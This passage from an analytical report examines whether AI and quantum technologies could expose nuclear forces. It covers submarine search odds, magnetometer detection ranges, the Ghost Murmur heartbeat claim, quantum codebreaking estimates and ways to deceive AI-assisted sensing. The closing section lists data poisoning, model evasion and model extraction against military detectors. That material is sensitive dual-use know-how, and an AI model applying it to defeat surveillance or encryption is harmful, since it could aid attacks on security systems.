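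Even a network that worked as planned would mainly threaten American attack submarines, which have to come close to China to fight there. American SSBNs can stay in the open ocean because their missiles can reach targets thousands of miles away. The network would also help China protect its own SSBNs by detecting the attack submarines sent to follow them.

### From one detection to a whole fleet

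A hydrophone array in a strait can detect a submarine passing at noon. At 10 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square kilometres by midnight. To destroy a fleet's ability to retaliate, an attacker would have to know where all the boats at sea were at the same time.

Stefanick estimates how hard it would be to find SSBNs with attack submarines, using an example that favours the hunter. Five Russian or Chinese SSBNs patrol 3 million square kilometres, each in its own region. The United States knows the regions and sends two attack submarines to each. They travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres and never have a false alarm. If the SSBNs stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they can enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding all five is only about 10 per cent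 after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days.

The sonar equation shows what AI could change. The table applies a 3-decibel gain to Stefanick's example, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Chance that at least one stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km, as in the example | 10% | 90% |
| 14 km (spherical spreading) | 23% | 77% |
| 20 km (cylindrical spreading) | 45% | 55% |

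AI would thus help the search significantly, but success would still be unlikely. The hunters would also have to keep following each boat they found until they had found them all. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but only a poor estimate of its distance, so a follower has to manoeuvre to work out where the boat is. To do this, it must be faster than its target and still quiet. American submarines had that advantage over Soviet ones in the Cold War and often followed them from port, which avoided the need to search for them. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

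### Which submarines are most exposed?

A submarine's noise matters most in determining how easily it can be found. A submarine 10 decibels louder than another can be heard 3 to 10 times as far away, depending on how the sound spreads. The same improvement in sonar processing from AI also adds more detection range against a louder submarine. Under spherical spreading, a 3-decibel gain would extend the range from 2 to 2.8 kilometres for a very quiet submarine, but from 30 to 42 kilometres for a noisy one. Submarines with older designs or poorly maintained machinery are therefore the easiest for better software to detect.

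China's current SSBNs are noisier than British and American ones, according to RUSI, and they would have to pass through narrow straits to reach the open Pacific. Their newer missile, the JL-3, reduces that weakness because its range of more than 10,000 kilometres could let them strike much of the American west coast from waters near China, where Chinese ships and aircraft can threaten the forces hunting them. Stefanick quotes a retired US Navy intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis had begun.

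Small fleets are exposed for a different reason, which is that they have few boats at sea at once. In Stefanick's example, any one boat has about a 38 per cent chance of staying hidden for 60 days, while the chance that at least one of five boats does so is 90 per cent. Britain normally has one SSBN at sea, and India has one at sea only occasionally. The risk to British boats is far lower than in the example because they are much quieter than it assumes and can hide in the Atlantic.

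## What can quantum sensors detect?

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and seawater does not hide the distortion. Quantum sensors can measure very small magnetic changes, but the distortion fades so fast with distance that even a far better sensor would add little range. This supports Sanchez's conclusion that quantum sensors do not address the current limits on detection, although some analysts expect the sensors to expose submarines. Other quantum sensors measure gravity, time or motion, and some of them may help submarines stay hidden.

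### How an atomic magnetometer works

An atomic magnetometer measures a magnetic field by timing how fast atoms wobble in it. A small glass cell holds a gas such as rubidium or helium, whose atoms act like spinning magnets. A laser lines them up, and the surrounding field makes them wobble like tilted tops at a rate proportional to its strength. The light leaving the cell varies at the same rate. Rubidium-87 atoms wobble about seven times a second for each nanotesla (a billionth of a tesla), or about 350,000 times a second in the Earth's field of roughly 50,000 nanotesla.

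The rate depends on the atom, so the sensor hardly drifts. The sensor also measures the total strength of the field, which is useful on a moving aircraft. An ordinary fluxgate magnetometer measures the field in only one direction, so tilting it by a millionth of a degree can produce a false change of 0.9 picotesla (a picotesla is a thousandth of a nanotesla).

*Sensibility about Sensing* (Rand, 2024) compared the published performance of several designs. The table gives the order of magnitude of each design's internal noise in a measurement of about a second.

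| Magnetometer | Noise (picotesla) | Main difficulty outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Optically pumped helium | 1 | Performance depends on its angle to the Earth's field |
| Diamond | 1 | Needs better diamonds; smaller ones may be less sensitive |
| Cold atom | 100 | Needs extreme cooling; very early technology |
| SQUID (a superconducting loop) | 0.001 | Usually needs extreme cooling; noisier when it moves |
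| SERF (a dense atomic vapour) | 0.0001 | Works only in a narrow range of conditions |

Rand found that the newer designs do not outperform the older ones, though some are smaller or easier to run. The diamond sensor, for example, uses nitrogen atoms beside gaps in the crystal and works at room temperature. PRISMA++'s *Diamond magnetometers can open a new window into heart activity* (2026) describes a portable version, built like an endoscope, that measures the heart's magnetic field.

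Navies already use quantum magnetometers. The Canadian company CAE sells a helium magnetometer for hunting submarines from aircraft (Coy, 2025, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*). Because the technology is already in use, Coy expects any improvement to be gradual.

### Gravity, time and quantum radar

A quantum gravimeter drops a cloud of very cold atoms in a vacuum and uses laser pulses to measure how fast they fall. Its main advantage is that it stays accurate for longer than many ordinary gravimeters, which hang a weight on a spring that slowly stretches, so they need recalibration. A quantum gravimeter could help find tunnels that hide missile launchers, but only from close by. A 6-metre-wide tunnel centred 10 metres below the instrument weakens gravity by about one part in 13 million, which a good stationary gravimeter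 can measure.

Submarines are much harder to find this way. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the gravity around it. Even without this offset, a 20,000-tonne submarine would change gravity one kilometre away by only about one part in 7 billion.

Atomic clocks count the oscillations of atoms, which are steadier than those of the quartz crystals in ordinary clocks. They help other sensors work together but detect nothing themselves. Receivers can locate a radio transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each one, and a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of signal travel. Better clocks could keep the receivers synchronised for longer while an opponent jams satellite navigation.

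Quantum radar creates pairs of linked light or microwave signals, sends out one of each pair and keeps the other. Comparing the returning signal with the stored one helps separate a faint echo from background noise. In theory, the best version matches an ordinary radar with four times the power, but only when the signals are extremely weak. Because a radar's range grows with the fourth root of its power, this would extend the range by about 40 per cent. An ordinary radar can get the same benefit by transmitting more power, and neither kind can detect a submerged submarine.

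China has claimed that its "photon catcher" quantum radar can detect the American F-22 stealth fighter, according to 19FortyFive's *China Is Now Trying to Use Fancy Quantum Sensors*. Quantum imaging, a related technology that uses light, already has a few commercial products, such as a gas leak detector. Advanced military versions will probably take more than five years, according to *Quantum Technologies for Air and Space (Part 3 of 3)*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre.

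### The cube law

From far enough away, a submarine's magnetic field looks like that of a bar magnet, or dipole. Along the magnet's axis, its strength is

B = (2 × 10⁻⁷) × m / r³

where B is in tesla, r is the distance in metres and m is the magnetic moment, a measure of the magnet's strength, in ampere square metres. For an assumed moment of 100,000, the field is 160 picotesla at 500 metres, 20 at one kilometre and 0.16 at five kilometres. The Earth's field is about 50 million picotesla.

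A target's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so a target ten times as far away produces a thousandth of the field at the sensor. A sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can therefore detect the same target at most ten times as far away, and one ten times more sensitive at most 2.2 times as far away. These gains are possible only if nothing else disturbs the measurement, but the Earth's field constantly fluctuates, and both the seabed rocks and the aircraft carrying the sensor are magnetic.

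### Two technical assessments

Coy's undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculates what a magnetometer would measure near a Columbia-class boat, the next American SSBN. Coy treated the hull as a steel ellipsoid 171 metres long and 13 metres wide, calculated how strongly the Earth's field would magnetise it, and added the hull's field to the Earth's. In an example from the Pacific, the magnetic moment along the hull was 1.65 million ampere square metres.

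That moment seems too high, because Coy's formula and stated value for the hull's magnetic susceptibility give less than 300,000, even for a hull lying along the Earth's field. Too high a moment overstates the detection range, so correcting it would strengthen Coy's conclusion that quantum magnetometers will have only a limited effect. Coy rounded the moment to 1 million when estimating detection ranges. The table applies the cube law to that figure and to the assumed 100,000.

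| Weakest field the sensor can pick out | Basis | Range for a moment of 100,000 | Range for a moment of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 picotesla | Noise left after processing in an airborne study that Coy cites | 1.3 km | 2.7 km |
| 1 picotesla | Internal noise of a helium magnetometer | 2.7 km | 5.8 km |
| 0.1 picotesla | Coy's assumption for a future sensor | 5.8 km | 13 km |
| 0.001 picotesla | Internal noise of a SQUID | 27 km | 58 km |

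The first row is close to the 1,200 metres that CAE advertises for its helium sensor. Coy gives about 10 kilometres as the near-term maximum, but the last row shows that this is not a physical limit, since a SQUID could detect a submarine from much farther away if the sea and sky produced no magnetic noise. The case against long-range detection therefore depends mainly on environmental noise, which Coy discusses but does not model.

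A network to make the oceans transparent would need about a million floating sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres, according to an estimate Coy takes from Rand's 2023 doctoral dissertation. They would cover about 314 million square kilometres, most of the world's ocean. A navy that knew its opponent's patrol area would need only about 32,000 sensors to cover 10 million square kilometres. If each sensor had a range of 1.3 kilometres, covering the same area would take nearly 2 million.

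Rand similarly estimated detection ranges but assumed that the submarine suppresses 99 per cent of its magnetic signature, which shortens every range by a factor of 4.6. How much real submarines suppress their signatures is secret, but several methods exist. Navies demagnetise hulls in special facilities, onboard coils can generate an opposing field, and the Soviet Union built some submarines from titanium, which is barely magnetic. A captain can also steer across the Earth's field to reduce the magnetism it induces in the hull.

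Rand concludes that quantum sensors will bring only incremental improvements, and that strategists will disagree about how much those matter. Strategists who think deterrence requires only that some submarines survive would consider the sensors truly destabilising only if they could find, track and help destroy all of them. Those who want to limit the damage from a nuclear war would value finding even one more submarine. Coy's agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Coy relies on Rand's dissertation for both the range formula and the network estimate.

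### What AI noise removal can recover

Software can remove noise it can predict. A drone's motors and metal parts create magnetic fields that change as it manoeuvres, and a model can learn this pattern from flight data and subtract it. Software can also subtract natural fluctuations that affect the whole region, using readings from a second magnetometer some distance away, and the magnetism of the seabed, using an earlier survey. AI may do this better than older methods when several sources of noise interact. Coy suggests that machine learning could extend detection ranges more than better sensors alone would.

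If AI removed 90 per cent of the noise that remains after today's processing, the detection range for a magnetic moment of 100,000 would rise from 1.3 to 2.7 kilometres, and each sensor would cover more than four times the area. That would help a navy guard a strait but would still leave most of an ocean unwatched.

AI cannot recover a signal that leaves no distinguishable trace in the data. The noise inside a sensor is random, so it has no pattern to learn. Averaging measurements reduces this noise, but cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as long, and an aircraft soon flies past a submarine. Distance also makes the submarine's signal harder to recognise. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second passes the magnetic disturbance of a submarine one kilometre away in roughly ten seconds. At ten kilometres it would take about 100 seconds, and a change that slow looks more like natural drift in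 the Earth's magnetic field.

Two magnetometers mounted a short distance apart can cancel noise from distant sources, because such noise affects both almost equally. But the difference a submarine causes between their readings falls with the fourth power of its distance, so a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity would extend the detection range by a factor of only 5.6.

Quantum Brilliance, which makes diamond sensors, argues that the quality of information matters more than sensitivity. Its sensors record both the strength and direction of a field, which could help software separate a target from the background. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is consistent with Coy's finding that noise is the main obstacle.

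### Drone trials in China and Australia

In April 2025, researchers at the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation published a study of a drone-mounted magnetometer. The device addresses the blind zones that older sensors have near the equator, where the Earth's magnetic field runs almost parallel to the surface. It was highly accurate in sea trials, but the researchers wanted to test it in harsher conditions before calling it operational, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Tests Drone-Mounted Quantum Sensor That Could Reshape Submarine Detection* (2025).

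The press made stronger claims. Despite its title, BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good* says that submarines are unlikely to become obsolete. It reports that the Chinese sensor matches CAE's performance at much lower cost. If so, the cube law implies about the same range, roughly 1,200 metres. The BGR and 19FortyFive articles appear to rest on the same Chinese study, so they count as one piece of evidence.

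Lower cost could matter more than sensitivity. A drone flying at 100 km/h that detected every submarine within 1.2 kilometres on either side would search 240 square kilometres an hour. About 175 such drones, flying in relays, could cover a million square kilometres in a day, and a large navy might be able to afford them. But submarines could slip into water the drones had already searched, as in Stefanick's example. Wrecks and magnetic rocks would cause false alarms, and drones far from home would be easy to shoot down.

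A second Chinese team, at Northwestern Polytechnical University, proposes to detect a submarine's wake instead of its hull. Moving seawater carries charged particles through the Earth's magnetic field, creating a faint magnetic field. 19FortyFive relays the claim that a submarine cannot eliminate this signal. However, the submarine can weaken it by moving slowly and staying deep.

*Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (Australian Defence Magazine, 3 December 2026) reports that a drone carrying a rubidium magnetometer detected a shipwreck off South Australia. QuantX Labs built the system with government money and uses AI to separate targets from noise. The trial shows that the sensor can work on a drone despite the aircraft's own magnetism. But the operators knew where the wreck was, and unlike a submarine, a wreck does not move or have measures to reduce its magnetic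 signature. The article gives no flying height, detection range or false-alarm rate, so the result does not show how far away the system could detect a submarine.

CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* goes much further, predicting a breakthrough that will "radically change both conventional and nuclear warfare" and could nullify weapons that rely on stealth. Chávez and Yao (2026) make a more modest case in *Quantum's Quietest Branch*. They consider magnetometers ready for the battlefield, with uses that include finding submarines and mines and mapping underground areas. All of these are possible at short range, so their view is compatible with Coy's. The CSIS prediction would require either a much longer range or very many sensors close to the submarines.

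### Ghost Murmur

In April 2026, Iran shot down an American F-15E, and US forces rescued its two crew members separately. The New York Post then reported that the CIA had found the second man by detecting his heartbeat with Ghost Murmur, a long-range quantum magnetometer, and using AI to separate the signal from noise. Press accounts put the range at about 40 miles (64 kilometres).

Officials have confirmed only part of this. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency had used "exquisite technologies" to find the airman in a mountain crevice and had spread false information to mislead Iranian searchers. The CIA declined to identify the technology, according to *‘I’d love to keep that a secret, Mr. President’* (Cooper, Toropin and Amiri, 2026). President Trump said the airman had called for help with a "beeper-type apparatus", and that officials had kept a camera on a moving figure for 45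 minutes at night. Defense One's *CIA deception campaign helped rescue downed airman in Iran, director says* (2026) took the remark about the camera to mean a drone or satellite. Two sources told Axios that both men had used their communications equipment to make contact after ejecting (*Second crew member from F-15 downed in Iran rescued by U.S. forces*, 2026).

*Ghost Murmur* (2026), an article on Military.com, reports that no agency has confirmed detecting a heartbeat. Even in the Post's account, the airman came out of hiding to use his locator beacon, according to a Newsweek report in the Miami Herald (2026). A beacon and a camera that works at night would be enough to explain the rescue.

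The cube law makes the heartbeat claim almost impossible to believe. In Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*, the physicist John Wikswo says that the heart's field is barely detectable at the chest, about 10 centimetres from its source. One kilometre is 10,000 times as far, so the field there is a trillionth as strong. Even a generous 100 picotesla at 10 centimetres would fall to a ten-billionth of a picotesla at one kilometre, a million times weaker than the internal noise of the most sensitive magnetometer in Rand's comparison. At 40 miles the field would be another 260,000 times weaker.

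AI could not make up the difference. Even at one kilometre, with no noise except the sensor's own, averaging would take about 30,000 years to bring out the signal. A real search would also pick up the heartbeats of sheep and dogs, the physicist Chad Orzel told Scientific American. He suspects the story was a joke or deliberate disinformation. The CIA may well have secret sensors, but the magnetic field they measure would still weaken with distance in the same way. By the same formula, a submarine with a magnetic moment of 100,000 ampere square metres produces 100 picotesla at nearly 600 metres, which is why magnetometers are useful for finding submarines but not a person in a desert.

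### Navigation for submarines

A submerged submarine cannot receive GPS, so it uses inertial navigation, which estimates position from measurements of acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements accumulate, so a gyroscope that drifts by a thousandth of a degree an hour can put the estimated position off by about 110 metres after an hour and 2.7 kilometres after a day. To correct the error by satellite, the submarine has to raise an antenna to or near the surface, where radar or a camera might detect it.

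Quantum inertial sensors use falling atoms instead of moving parts or the circulating laser light of a ring laser gyroscope. They should drift less. In Rand's survey, cold-atom gyroscopes drift by 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ degrees a second, which corresponds to 1 to 100 metres a day. But the survey lists even lower drift for the best ring laser gyroscopes, and the cold-atom devices need bulky equipment.

Matching measurements to a map may help more. A submarine could measure the local magnetic field or gravity, compare the readings with a chart and correct its position estimate without surfacing or making a sound. According to a 2026 conference abstract from UDT, an undersea defence event, such navigation was orders of magnitude more accurate in field trials than high-end inertial systems alone. This promotional abstract is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a long patrol. The method would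 work only where the charts are good and the field or gravity varies enough to distinguish one place from another.

An SSBN that made fewer trips towards the surface would be less exposed to detection, so quantum sensors could make submarines safer as well as easier to find. Underwater drones, including those that hunt submarines, would also benefit. Rand also considers quantum accelerometers and gyroscopes likely to reduce some missile guidance errors, which would make missiles in silos easier to destroy.

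## What could quantum computers add?

Quantum computers almost certainly play no part in intelligence fusion today. Navies already use some quantum sensors, but quantum computers are too small and make too many errors to process real sensor data. Giordano (2026), in *Quantum Technologies*, describes them as mainly research platforms. He adds that a January 2026 advisory from the Pentagon's inspector general cited an internal consensus that demonstrable capability was 10 to 15 years away. Quantum computers' most likely future contribution is breaking the encryption on intercepted messages, which are one of the sources that fusion combines.

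### Why only some problems get faster

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of both in which each value is weighted by a number called an amplitude. Twenty qubits together have an amplitude for each of about a million combinations of 0s and 1s.

Measuring the qubits returns only one of those combinations, at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. A quantum computer therefore cannot try every answer at once and read off the best. Before the measurement, its program has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, as waves do. Mathematicians know how to do this for only some problems.

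### The machines in late 2026

Heat or vibration can change a qubit's state in the middle of a calculation. Engineers therefore spread the information over a group of physical qubits, which acts as one logical qubit, and check the group repeatedly for errors. A bigger group can correct more errors but also creates more. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the rule for a common family of codes:

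logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical parts, p_th is a threshold and d, the code distance, measures the size of the group. If p is below the threshold, each increase of d by 2 divides the logical error rate by p_th/p. If p is above it, larger groups have higher logical error rates. Lavasani and colleagues at the company Quantinuum measured a factor of about 12 on the company's Helios processor. An earlier Google experiment, described in *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026), achieved a factor of 2.14.

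| Experiment | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, storage only | 1 | 101 | 1,430 errors per million correction cycles |
| Quantinuum, storage only, October 2026 | 1 | 73 | About 5 errors per million correction cycles |
| Quantinuum, calculation, March 2026 | 48 corrected, or 94 with error detection only | 98 on the processor | About 1 error per 10,000 logical operations |
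| IBM and the University of Chicago, calculation, November 2026 | 70 | Not stated | Logical error rates about a tenth of the physical ones |

Quantinuum's storage figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per million. *Quantinuum Squeezes 94 Logical Qubits from 98 Physical* (2026) gives the qubit counts for Quantinuum's March calculation, and The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum Researchers Demonstrate Quantum Computations With Dozens of Protected Logical Qubits* gives the error rate. Error detection alone is weaker protection, because the machine can notice a fault but has to discard the run.

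*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the IBM calculation took 15 minutes and was impractical for ordinary computers. The researchers chose the task because ordinary computers find it hard, and the answer has no military use.

### Searching a trillion measurements

Much of intelligence fusion is searching, and Grover's algorithm is the best-known quantum search method. If exactly one of a trillion unsorted records matches a missile launcher, an ordinary computer would have to check half a trillion records on average to find it. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N steps for N records, which is about 785,000 in this case.

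The algorithm starts by giving every record the same amplitude, one millionth. Each step reverses the sign of the matching record's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. Early steps each raise the matching record's amplitude by about two millionths. After k steps, the chance of measuring the right record is about sin²(2k/√N). This chance reaches 50 per cent after 393,000 steps and nearly 100 per cent after 785,000, then falls if the machine continues.

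The step count excludes the operations needed to look up all the records in superposition at each step. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), a paper on codebreaking, gives the size of one full lookup as 2^w − w − 1 Toffoli gates, where w is the number of bits in the address. A Toffoli gate is a basic but resource-intensive quantum operation. A table of 128 entries takes 120 gates. A trillion entries need a 40-bit address, so each of the 785,000 steps would take about 1.1 trillion gates. The whole search would take more than a million times as many operations as the ordinary one.

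A special quantum memory could in theory look up all the records in parallel, but it would need roughly a trillion quantum switches, and nobody has built one anywhere near that size. The trillion measurements would also have to be copied into it, and an ordinary computer could check each one during the copying. Loading the data might be worthwhile if analysts searched them many times, but data on moving launchers go out of date within minutes.

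Grover's search would also be slow. Sharma and Lau's figures imply that a machine with almost a million physical qubits would perform about 13,000 Toffoli gates a second. If lookups took no time and each comparison took 1,000 gates, the search would last about 17 hours. A single ordinary processor checking a billion records a second would need about eight minutes on average, and far less if the database were already sorted by place and time.

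### Scheduling satellites and matching tracks

Satellite scheduling avoids the loading problem, because a short list of requests can produce an enormous number of possible schedules. Fifty yes-or-no decisions about which images to take allow about 10^15 schedules, which Grover's algorithm could search in about 26 million steps. But ordinary scheduling software rules out large groups of bad schedules at once, so it usually finds a good one quickly without trying them all.

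Researchers have tried small satellite-scheduling problems on quantum annealers, special-purpose machines that search for good solutions without error correction. Another candidate is the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), which adjusts a quantum circuit by trial and error until it tends to produce good solutions. Nobody has proved that QAOA beats the best non-quantum methods on practical problems.

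Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran QAOA on up to 12 logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The problem they worked on did not involve satellites. In satellite scheduling, with one qubit for each yes-or-no decision, 12 qubits could represent 4,096 schedules, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

Matching detections to tracks is easier than the number of possible pairings suggests. Twenty detections can be paired with twenty tracks in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing in about 8,000 steps, and the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of tracks. Linking detections across three or more images is much harder, and a quantum computer might eventually help with that, although it could not make up for missing observations.

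### Quantum machine learning on satellite images

Quantum machine learning replaces part of a neural network or other learning method with a quantum circuit. In principle, 20 qubits could store a million-pixel image in their amplitudes. But loading each new image into those amplitudes generally takes about a million operations, and each measurement returns only 20 bits.

Experiments on satellite images usually get round this by having an ordinary network compress each image into a few numbers, which a circuit of a few qubits then uses to classify the image. A common test is EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 images, each 64 pixels square, of places such as forests, fields and housing. Ordinary networks already label about 98 per cent of them correctly, which leaves little room for improvement.

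The researchers often simulate the quantum circuit on an ordinary computer. This is a reasonable way to test an idea, but a circuit that a laptop can simulate cannot show a useful gain in speed. If the combined system scores well, that may also be mostly because of the ordinary network. A fair test would compare the combined system with an ordinary network of the same size and with the best ordinary network available. For missile launchers, the test would also have to include unfamiliar backgrounds and viewing angles, as Shaya's radar tests did.

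### Codebreaking with Shor's algorithm

Codebreaking suits a quantum computer much better, because it involves a huge calculation on a tiny input. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public number, but reading the message requires the primes. For the common 2,048-bit version, no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find the primes in a practical time.

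Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds the prime factors of a number by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. The quantum computer is needed only to find the period, which it does by making the amplitudes of wrong periods cancel.

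Estimates of the number of physical qubits required have fallen quickly. Sharma and Lau trace the decline from about 20 million to under a million, and estimates for newer designs are lower still.

| Estimate for one 2,048-bit RSA key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days |
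| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |

The lower figures depend on more ambitious hardware. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a machine made of movable atoms. They work at Oratomic, which has a commercial interest in that design. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes qubits that never suffer one of the two main types of error. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates about 100,000 qubits, using more efficient error-correcting codes. Cain and colleagues estimate that about 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a more modern type, in about ten days.

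Giordano cites a Congressional Research Service report that still gives the figure as 20 million qubits, so officials who rely on it may think they have more time than they do. AI is also helping to reduce the computation needed for factoring. Sharma and Lau describe another team that used a language model to search for better factoring circuits and brought the total below a billion Toffoli gates.

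Current quantum computers are still far from being able to run even Sharma and Lau's smaller design, which needs about 330 million Toffoli gates on 1,450 logical qubits per run. That gives roughly half a trillion chances for an error, before counting the several correction cycles that each gate takes. The error rate per cycle therefore has to be well below one in a trillion, while Quantinuum has reached about one in 200,000. If each step up in code size kept dividing the rate by 12, seven more steps would bring it to about one in seven trillion. Each logical qubit would then take 661 physical qubits, so the whole machine would need about 960,000, compared with 98 in Quantinuum's Helios, plus those that produce the Toffoli gates.

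### Messages stored for later

A state can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has the means. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American classified networks and intercepts foreign communications, warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already doing this, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026).

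Old messages decrypted by a quantum computer could reveal information that stays accurate for decades, such as the layout of a tunnel, the noise of a submarine class or the routines of a missile brigade. They would not reveal where a missile truck is today. A state might also improve its AI by matching decrypted movement orders with archived satellite images. This would give it confirmed sightings of launchers, which developers otherwise lack for training and testing their software.

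Shor's algorithm mainly threatens public-key methods such as RSA, which let two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Armed forces that distribute long secret keys in advance are much less exposed. The best known quantum attack on such a key is Grover's search, which would need more than 10^38 steps for a 256-bit key.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable methods with ones based on mathematical problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new American national security purchases must use it from 1 January 2027. A presidential order has moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch from 2035 to 2030. Switching does not protect messages that an opponent has already recorded, and some older equipment cannot be updated.

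### The weaknesses that AI found

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models and did not use a quantum computer. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

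The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Three days earlier, NSA and two other government bodies had also found no "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement. But NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

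A weakness in encryption does not necessarily give attackers a practical way to read messages. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence on 3 December that AI had cracked modern encryption. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the findings are. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

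Soghoian also warns against confusing these findings with research Anthropic published on 30 November, which weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the research offers no practical way to break them, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic had described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The new standards are still the better choice, but military systems that stay in service for decades need a way to replace them too.

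For intelligence fusion, qubit counts alone are therefore no longer enough to predict when encrypted messages will become readable. A state with advanced AI might turn a weakness in the encryption into a working attack before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

### Who pays for military quantum computing?

Several nuclear-armed states fund quantum computing through their defence ministries, mostly to find out whether it will work. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which tests whether any company's design could, by 2033, be worth more than it costs to run. Giordano expects the earlier military benefits to come from simulating materials such as propellants and batteries, and from solving some narrow optimisation problems. He also reports that the Pentagon had not made the required annual updates to its lists of near-term quantum capabilities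 and of the problems they might solve.

France's defence procurement agency launched Proqcima in 2024, a programme to develop prototypes with 128 logical qubits by 2032 and machines with 2,048 by 2035. The 2035 target exceeds the 1,450 logical qubits in Sharma and Lau's design, so such a machine could break RSA if its error rate were low enough. Britain's defence ministry acquired a small quantum computer from ORCA Computing in 2022 to explore possible uses. Israel's defence ministry has helped fund a national quantum computer, and the Indian army opened a quantum laboratory in 2021 whose research includes computing and secure communications.

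Military purposes are harder to identify in China and Russia, where the best-known projects belong to formally civilian bodies. A university in Hefei built China's leading machines, and Rosatom, the state nuclear company that also makes Russia's warheads, leads the Russian programme. China has also invested heavily in quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys that does not involve a quantum computer. On the scale of evidence used for AI, all these programmes count as budgets and official plans. They show that governments want the option of using quantum computers, but none shows a military using one to combine intelligence.

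## Can the watched side deceive AI-assisted sensing?

A state that wants to protect its missiles can hide them, surround them with decoys or corrupt the software that searches for them. Hiding and decoys are old methods that still work, and they fool people as well as machines. Methods aimed at the AI do very well in computer tests, but the few published tests with real vehicles gave mixed results.

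| Means | Example | Where it acts in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and concealment | Nets, tunnels, radar-absorbing covers | Collection: the sensor records little or nothing |
| Radar jamming | A transmitter drowns out the echo | Collection |
| Navigation jamming | A drone loses its satellite position | Collection, and later the alignment of its images with others |
| Forged imagery | A fake or altered satellite picture | Between collection and processing |
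| Physical decoys | A wooden or inflatable launcher | Processing: the detector labels a fake as real |
| Adversarial patterns | A printed design on a truck's roof | Processing: the detector misses or mislabels the truck |
| Corrupted training data | Wrongly labelled images in the training set | Before collection, when developers train the detector |
| False movement patterns | Empty convoys on a regular timetable | Fusion and assessment: analysts misjudge what is normal |

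### Attacks on the AI itself

Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) describes satellite monitoring as a contest between hiders and seekers, and sorts attacks on the seekers' AI into four types. Data poisoning contaminates the training images, so the model learns wrong labels. Model evasion alters a trained model's input, sometimes in ways too subtle for a person to notice. In data inference, an attacker works out which images trained the model, and this could reveal secret intelligence. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many queries and trains a copy on its answers.

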